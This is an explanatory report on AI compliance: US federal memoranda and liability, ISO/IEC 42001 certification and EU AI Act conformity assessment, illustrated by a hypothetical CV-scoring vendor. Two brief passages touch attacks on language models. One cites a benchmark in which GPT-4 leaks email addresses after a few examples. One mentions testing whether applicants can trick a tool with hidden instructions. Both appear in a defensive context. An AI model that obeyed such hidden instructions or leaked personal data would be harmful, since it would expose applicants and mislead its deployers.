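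The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, applies to new solicitations from October 2025 onward. Agencies' contracts must include terms on data rights and monitoring, and contracts for high-impact systems must also cover the minimum practices. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on "unbiased" language models. "Unbiased" here mainly means truthful and politically neutral, so meeting this term does not show that a tool treats men and women alike. OMB can replace these memoranda without Congress, so a vendor should check which ones a solicitation cites.

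Private buyers can put whatever terms they like in a contract. To enforce a term, a buyer has to show that the contract contains it, that the supplier broke it, and usually that the breach caused a loss. A term such as "The supplier shall follow the NIST AI RMF" would be hard to enforce because the framework leaves so many decisions to its users. The buyer should therefore attach specific tests and limits to the contract. Defence contracts have their own clauses on information security.

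### False claims of compliance

Even if a framework is voluntary, a company that falsely claims to follow it can violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive.

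The FTC has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to take part in the EU-US Privacy Shield, a voluntary data protection programme. In a settlement announced in December 2024, it also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. A company's first case of this kind often ends in an order without a fine, but breaking the order can lead to civil penalties. Companies may also face penalties under state consumer protection laws.

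Liability is greater when the customer is the federal government. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a sales director who never asked whether the required tests took place may still have acted knowingly. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and share the proceeds.

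The frontier laws have a more specific rule. The Illinois bill forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about complying with their own frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

### The standard of care in negligence

In a negligence suit, the injured person generally must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and as a result caused harm that the law compensates. Even if no statute mentions the AI RMF, an expert witness could use it to show what a careful company would have done, such as testing the system before release and naming someone who could switch it off.

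The defendant can cite the framework too, but following common practice does not guarantee a win. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm, although most tugs at the time did not carry the radios that would have warned their crews. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. A company that followed the AI RMF but accepted a plainly dangerous error rate could lose for the same reason.

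The negligence route matters most where AI can injure people or damage property, as in hospitals and vehicles. A rejected job applicant usually loses only income, which negligence law often does not compensate, so they would normally rely on discrimination law instead.

### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute requires frontier developers in general to submit their models for evaluation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary arrangement. The NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according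 to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are due before the control standards, so it is not clear which criteria they will use at first. Missing a deadline in a nonbinding accord breaks no law in itself, but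 a company that falsely announced a successful audit could face a deception case.

The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. Lathrop GPM connects the June order to a December 2025 order on federal preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this effort depends on Congress or the courts. Companies should continue to comply with a state law unless Congress or a court has suspended or overridden it.

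In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI for three years. Supporters wanted one set of national rules. Critics objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling" (quoted in Roll Call, 2026). TensorFeed argued that it would replace California's $1 million penalties with risk plans checked against voluntary standards. The case for uniformity is weaker for frontier models than for hiring tools. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three.

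Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which proposed independent audits and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

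| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the evaluation is for |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent verification organisations | Oversight without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval, which a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Checking models against government safety standards before internal use or release |

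The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. None of the three proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

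### One screening tool, three customers

Suppose that in March 2027 a vendor with 40 employees sells a CV-scoring tool, built on another company's language model, to a warehouse operator in Texas, a hotel chain in Colorado and a federal agency. On its website, the vendor describes the tool as "fully compliant with the NIST AI RMF". In the vendor's own tests, the tool rejects 15% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men.

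| Route | Texas warehouse operator | Colorado hotel chain | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No duty to follow the AI RMF; a ban on intentional discrimination | No duty to follow the AI RMF; duties on documents, notices and human review | No general statute makes the vendor follow the AI RMF |
| Safe harbour | Possible, if the vendor discovers its own violation in one of the four ways | None for following a framework | None under the contract unless its terms provide one |
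| Agency rules | Do not apply | Do not apply | The agency must meet OMB's minimum practices if the tool is high-impact |
| Contract | Binding as signed | Binding, except terms that shift liability for a party's own discrimination | Binding, probably with terms on testing, monitoring and political neutrality |
| Deceptive claims | FTC and state consumer law | FTC and state consumer law | The False Claims Act as well, if a false statement affects payment |
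| Negligence | The AI RMF may serve as evidence | The AI RMF may serve as evidence | The AI RMF may serve as evidence |

The 7-point difference does not by itself violate Texas's AI act. If an internal review finds that an engineer deliberately lowered the scores of applicants over 50, the vendor can try to use the safe harbour. It would need the review report and evidence that it substantially complied with the Generative AI Profile at the time. A court might still have to decide whether the engineer's intent counts as the company's.

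In Colorado, the vendor must give the hotel chain the required documents, and the hotel chain must notify applicants and offer human review. A rejected woman could bring a discrimination claim and use the difference as evidence. The vendor's work under the AI RMF might help explain its decisions, but would not make the vendor immune.

The agency would probably treat the tool as high-impact if the scores largely decide who gets an interview. It would then need test results and continuing access from the vendor. If the contract requires notice of every model update, a vendor that installs one without telling the agency has broken the contract, even if the new version works better.

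The website's claim that the tool is "fully compliant" creates a risk with all three customers. Buyers could reasonably take it to mean that somebody had checked the tool against all 72 subcategories, and the framework has no pass mark to support a claim of compliance. If the vendor has itself assessed the tool against 31 subcategories, it could write: "In March 2027 we assessed this tool against 31 of the 72 subcategories of AI RMF 1.0. No outside organisation has checked our assessment."

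## Getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 provides an outside auditor's judgement of how a vendor manages AI. The vendor's own assessment, even if described honestly, may not persuade a cautious buyer. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems.

### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) contain the requirements for the management system. They follow the same order as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its system.

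| Clause | What the company must do | Evidence an auditor might request |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its roles, the people with a stake in its AI, and the system's boundaries | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibility | The policy; job descriptions |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Risk register; impact assessment; Statement of Applicability |
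| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff; control documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Dated results |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Audit reports; minutes |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Records of corrective action |

The risk assessment under clause 6 covers consequences for the company, individuals and society. The company estimates how serious and how likely each one is, then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI system impact assessment covers only what the system could do to people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse, and its results feed into the risk assessment. For a CV-scoring tool, the impact assessment would start with applicants who could miss out on a job, while the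 vendor's risk register might also include the loss of a contract.

ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on managing these risks. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance. A company can use it to design its risk process but cannot be certified to it. A supplier that advertises an "ISO/IEC 23894 certificate" has either misunderstood the document or is trying to mislead its customers.

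### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

A control is a measure that changes a risk or keeps it in check. The company decides which controls it needs, then compares its list with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. The annex contains 38 controls, as set out in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard. People usually count nine control objectives, one for each heading, although the life cycle heading has two.

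| Heading | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing, aligning and reviewing the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way for people to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff |
| A.5 Impacts | 4 | Effects on individuals and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring and logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Origin, quality and preparation of data |
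| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User information, reports of harm, incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Responsible use, within the intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Duties of suppliers, partners and customers |

The Statement of Applicability lists the controls the company considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. A company can leave out a control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, unless a law or contract requires it, and can add controls of its own. Two certified companies may therefore operate quite different sets of controls.

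### Choosing the scope and preparing

Suppose the 40-person vendor of the CV-scoring tool also sells a tool that scores recorded video interviews. The vendor wants a certificate quickly, but its records for the interview tool are poor, so it defines its scope as "development and supply of the CV-scoring tool".

The standard permits this, because a management system can cover part of an organisation. The certifying body must still ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers connections to services outside the scope. The vendor can leave out the interview tool but could hardly exclude the team that tests the CV tool.

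The vendor then applies to a certifying body and discloses its outsourced processes and any consultants who helped it. Before the auditors arrive, the vendor must run an internal audit and a management review. It can hire an outsider for the internal audit, but not the certifying body. Nobody should audit their own job, so at a firm of this size a trained finance manager could do the internal audit.

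### The external audit

The external audit has two stages. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifying bodies, reproduces most of the rules.

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. The vendor's Statement of Applicability excludes two controls. The auditors accept the exclusion of A.7.6, on preparing data, because the tool runs on another company's language model and the vendor prepares no training data. The vendor also excludes A.8.3, which would give outsiders a way to report harm, arguing that applicants deal with its customers. But its own impact assessment lists rejected applicants as the people most affected, so the auditors report the exclusion as an area of concern. The vendor adds a reporting form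 before stage 2.

In Stage 2, auditors test whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of records. The vendor released 12 versions of its tool last year and skipped its own bias test for one of them. If the auditors pick four releases at random, they have a one in three chance of finding the missing test. At the closing meeting, they must tell the client that they worked from a sample and that their conclusions are therefore uncertain.

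A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missed test is probably minor, but it would be major if staff skipped the test whenever a deadline was close. Several minor failures against the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

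The auditors must cite the requirement and the evidence, but they may not suggest the cause or the solution. The vendor corrects the immediate problem by running the missing test. It then looks for the cause and finds that engineers can publish a release without filling in the test form. As its corrective action, it makes the software block any release that has no test result. It also checks the other releases for the same gap, and later checks whether the block works.

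For a minor nonconformity, the certifying body can issue the certificate once it has accepted the company's plan to address it. For a major one, it must first verify that the company has carried out the correction and corrective action. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

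### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifying body carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and a renewal audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

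Between visits, the company must report major changes without delay. Suppose the CV vendor starts to train the language model further on its customers' past hiring decisions. The vendor now prepares training data, so its reason for excluding A.7.6 no longer holds. It must reassess the risks and issue a new Statement of Applicability. The certificate names the version of the statement it is based on, so a customer can check whether the two still match.

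### Demands on the certifying body

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, from food safety to energy. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, added rules for AI. A certifying body may not advise its AI clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not outsource the audit.

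Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent auditing experience. The team as a whole must understand subjects such as data quality and bias. During a transition period that can run to the end of 2027, a team leader can count information security audits in place of AI audits. A buyer who wants to rely on a certificate could therefore ask how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits the team leader had already worked on.

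If a client refuses to show confidential material such as source code or raw data, the certifying body must decide whether it can still audit properly. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

ISO/IEC 42006 also governs the length of the audit, which depends mainly on how many people work on AI and what role the company plays. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives these figures in auditor days:

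| People involved in AI | Company that designs, builds and deploys AI | Developer, provider or user | Company with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

The headcount includes contractors and support staff, converted to full-time equivalents. If the headcount is 30 and the vendor has several roles, the audit takes 11.5 days, or just under six days each for two auditors. In that time they have to check seven clauses and up to 38 controls, and write their report. The standard doesn't require them to test a model themselves, and they would have little time left to do so.

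### Cost, duration and uptake

Certifying bodies set their own fees. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, the vendor's 11.5 days would cost $23,000, before travel, yearly surveillance audits and the vendor's own staff time. Preparation will often cost more than the audit. It also takes longer, because auditors need records to sample, and a firm with no management system needs some months of normal work to produce them. CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy, warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors.

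There is no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly figures, covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, it reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is recent in some countries. The United Kingdom's national accreditation body approved its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026.

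### A valid certificate for a different product

The Colorado hotel chain now buys the vendor's interview tool. The vendor's website displays "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on every page, including the tool's page. The certificate is genuine and current, but no auditor has examined how the vendor manages the interview tool.

The certifying body's rules forbid this use of the certificate. NABCB's checklist requires a certifier to stop clients from implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope, or that it certifies a product. The certifier can demand a correction and, if necessary, suspend or withdraw the certificate. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the hotel chain is better placed to notice it than an auditor who visits once a year.

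The hotel chain should ask for the certificate itself and look for the product's name in the scope. AWS's 2024 certificate, for example, covered four named services, so it was not evidence about AWS's other AI services. The hotel chain should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, but the vendor might refuse, because the standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A buyer with enough bargaining power can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

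The Texas warehouse operator bought the CV tool, which is within the scope of the vendor's certificate. The operator therefore has evidence that the vendor runs a process for testing the tool, but not that the tool passed any test the operator chose. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### Does certifying management make systems safer?

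Saparning raises the main objection to ISO/IEC 42001, that it certifies procedures and not AI systems. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that frameworks and standards of this kind name risks without showing how to test a real system for them. Their example is the tendency of GPT-4-0314, an older OpenAI model, to reveal email addresses entered earlier in the conversation. In published benchmark results, the model revealed the addresses in 0% of trials when asked directly, 51% after one example of a model giving such information away, and 84% after three examples.

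Control A.6.2.4 requires a company to define its own tests and the criteria for using them. A company that tested only direct requests would have recorded a perfect score, and its paperwork could have been in order. An auditor who knew enough about language models to notice the missing tests might still object, since clause 9.1 requires monitoring methods that give valid results. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for a firm that sells audits of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, although the benchmark figures come from other researchers.

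Defenders reply that testing depends on good management. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing AI risk, data security and privacy. The CV vendor's missing bias test supports this view. The vendor already had a suitable test, but engineers could skip it, and an outside test of any other release would not have revealed that. The audit led to a change that affects every later release.

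Neither side offers data on whether certified companies run safer or fairer systems than uncertified ones. The defenders are probably right that good controls do not last without good management, but a well-managed company can keep applying a weak test for years. ISO/IEC 42006 allows both kinds of check, since a management system certificate can form part of a separate scheme that certifies AI products. Where no such scheme exists, the buyer has to find someone who can judge whether the vendor's tests were hard enough.

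## Meeting the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

From December 2027, a company will have to show that a new high-risk AI system meets the AI Act before selling it in the European Union. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not be enough, because it covers only how the company manages AI. Most companies will be allowed to carry out the required conformity assessment themselves.

The act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU and excludes systems made only for military use.

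A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in the act's Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or policing. Dhiman notes that this classification depends on the list, not on how likely or severe the harm is measured to be. A CV-scoring tool is therefore high-risk regardless of how many applicants it ranks.

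### The duties for high-risk systems

| Duty | Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; test against limits set in advance |
| Data | 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data; look for biases and act on them |
| Documentation and logs | 11–12 | Write a technical file; make the system record events automatically |
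| Information for deployers | 13 | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits |
| Human oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of each, including resistance to attacks on the data and the model |
| Quality management | 17 | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibilities |

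The Act requires providers to address both security and bias, so they can't drop one and explain why, as they could under the AI RMF. Article 15 covers how well the finished system resists attack, while Article 10 mainly covers biases in the data. A tool built on balanced data can still reject more women than men, and the provider would have to address that under Article 9, which covers risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

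The act does not set a maximum error rate or a maximum difference between groups. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that it offers little guidance on how to make "accuracy" or "fairness" measurable for an assessor. But Article 9 requires providers to choose their measures and thresholds before testing. A system can therefore fail to meet its provider's thresholds, and an authority can object that those thresholds were too lenient.

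Some bias tests need sensitive data. For example, a tester must know which applicants are blind to find out whether a tool disadvantages them, but EU law restricts the use of health data. Article 4a, which the EU added in July 2026, permits this use if other data, such as invented CVs, would not work. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Deployers have the same permission, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

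Some providers can meet the security duty through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity rules and its declaration of conformity covers the relevant requirements. The July amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act so that providers can find it more easily, but do not change it. They contain no similar provision for bias.

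### How harmonised standards fill in the detail

A harmonised standard translates the act's general requirements into more specific ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to European standards organisations. For the AI Act, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC committees draft the standard. The Commission then reviews the finished standard, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette.

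This citation gives the standard its legal effect. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies states that a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still find that the system breaks the law, but it has to overcome the presumption. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show in another way that its system complies.

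CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard for the act, which covers quality management. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN and CENELEC have been working on separate standards for the other main subjects:

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
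| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Not yet published when EN 18286 came out |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Not yet published when EN 18286 came out |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Not yet published when EN 18286 came out |

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the *Official Journal*, so a provider should check there before relying on one. Drafts, marked "prEN", give no presumption, and neither do published standards that the *Official Journal* has not yet listed. EN 18286 covers the provider's procedures, so a provider that follows it must still show separately that its system is accurate and secure, and that it has dealt with bias.

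The committees that write these standards make choices that are not purely technical. For instance, a standard on bias might specify which groups to compare, which affects who gets protection. Outsiders can find the committees' work hard to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

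### Internal control or a notified body

The act has two assessment procedures of its own. In one, internal control, the provider makes three checks, listed in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical file to judge whether the AI system meets the act's requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the file.

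The other procedure involves a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessor examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can ask for the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's are not convincing. It can get access to the trained model only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. A certificate lasts up to four years for systems listed in Annex III and up to five for products, with periodic audits during that time. This procedure goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which does not require anyone to test a model.

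| Type of system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as tools for hiring, credit or education | Internal control |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements |

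The biometric category covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics. It does not cover a face-matching tool that only confirms an employee's identity at a door. A police system that searches a crowd for suspects is covered, and a public authority acts as its notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Providers of biometric systems cannot choose internal control until standards or specifications cover all the requirements.

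The act does not require an outside check for some high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. According to its recitals, which explain its reasoning, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and these systems carry different risks. The lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend it to other Annex III systems, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

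Carnahan and Phelps held that, in general, a provider's own declaration is enough if failures do little harm or if penalties and market checks are adequate. A rejected job application can do serious harm, so the case for internal control depends on how well the authorities check systems and enforce penalties after the sale.

There is also a shortage of assessors for regulated products, so notified bodies that already assess these products may assess the AI in them too, if they have shown that they meet certain independence and competence requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

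### A CV-scoring tool goes on sale in Spain

Suppose the 40-person vendor from the earlier examples wants to sell its CV-scoring tool to a Spanish supermarket chain in February 2028. It has never sold the tool in the EU.

**Classification.** The tool is high-risk because Annex III includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The act exempts some preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling. The tool therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if, as the vendor's sales director argues, it only prepares a decision that recruiters make. The vendor is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. If the chain resold the tool under its own brand, it would become a provider too.

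The tool runs on another company's language model, so the vendor cannot answer every question about the training data. The act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to provide the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. Since July 2026, the act's fines have also covered breaches of this duty.

Before testing the tool, the vendor decides that the rejection rates for qualified applicants with and without a disability may differ by at most 3 percentage points. Invented CVs do not reproduce the layouts that blind applicants' software creates, so the vendor uses 400 real ones under Article 4a. The tool rejects 22% of the qualified blind applicants and 10% of the others. Engineers find that it misreads the layout and fix the fault, which brings the rates to 12% and 10%. The vendor then deletes the health data and keeps the results. It also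 tests whether applicants can trick the tool with hidden instructions, because a tool that any applicant can trick would fall short of Article 15 even if it were fair.

The technical file describes the tool's purpose and design, the data, the risks, the test results, the security measures and how recruiters can overrule a score. It also lists the standards the vendor applied and includes the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. As a small company, the vendor can use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The vendor can also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simpler way if it isn't part of a larger group of companies.

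**Assessment and declaration.** The vendor carries out the three checks of internal control. The act does not require the assessor to be independent of the development team, though an independent assessor would be a sensible choice. A manager then signs the EU declaration of conformity, in which the vendor takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. The vendor must keep the declaration and the file for ten years.

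**CE marking and registration.** The vendor adds the CE mark to the tool's interface because the tool has no physical packaging. The mark means that the provider declares conformity, even if no one else has tested the tool. The vendor appoints a representative in the EU and registers the tool in a public EU database, where the supermarket chain can read the declaration and the instructions before it buys.

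When using the tool, the chain must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. The chain must also tell applicants and its workers' representatives that it uses the tool. An applicant rejected on the basis of a score can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision.

**Monitoring after sale.** In June 2028 the supplier replaces its language model. The logs show that the tool now rejects 30% of qualified applicants over 50, up from 10%. The vendor has to correct the tool, disable it or withdraw it. If the tool's scores have led to a breach of EU age discrimination law, the vendor must report this to the authority as a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The vendor also has to repeat the conformity assessment, because the new model affects the tool's compliance and the vendor had not planned for the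 change in the original assessment.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance costs an additional €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk types. If the vendor also wanted to sell its tool for scoring video interviews, that tool would need a separate assessment. It might also be illegal, because since February 2025 the act has banned AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job candidates.

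### Fines and the authorities that impose them

| Breach | Maximum fine | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | National authorities or courts; the AI Office for the systems it supervises |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | The same |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | The same |
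| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and, in the first three rows, the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. If the CV vendor has a turnover of €6 million, its fine for breaching a high-risk duty cannot exceed €180,000. An order to withdraw the tool may harm it more than the fine. The supermarket chain, with a turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million for breaching its own duties as a deployer.

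Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which can demand the technical file and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They received their powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). A national equality body can also obtain the vendor's documents through the market surveillance authority. This may be the most realistic way for a group of rejected applicants to have the bias tests examined, because few of them could afford their own expert.

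The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and some other uses. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The CV vendor uses another company's model, so it answers to national authorities. If the model's developer sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would supervise it.

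The July amendments extended this role to cases where different companies in the same group make the model and the system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* calls this a significant expansion of the office's powers. The office's staff can enter business premises, copy or seal records, and order a company to give access to its AI system. A company can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses to comply.

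### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build their tools. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

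These duties are binding, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, and Meta announced that it would not sign. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard because, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes of practice do not "grant a presumption of conformity".

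Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. Developers choose their own evaluators, so an outside evaluation under the code is not an inspection by a regulator.

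The code also requires developers to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and offers a detailed checklist for allocating them. Assurance is the closest to auditing, since it means checking whether the company's risk management works.

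The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, to withdraw the model from the EU market.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

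The law that changed the dates, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models; powers of national market surveillance authorities |
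| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
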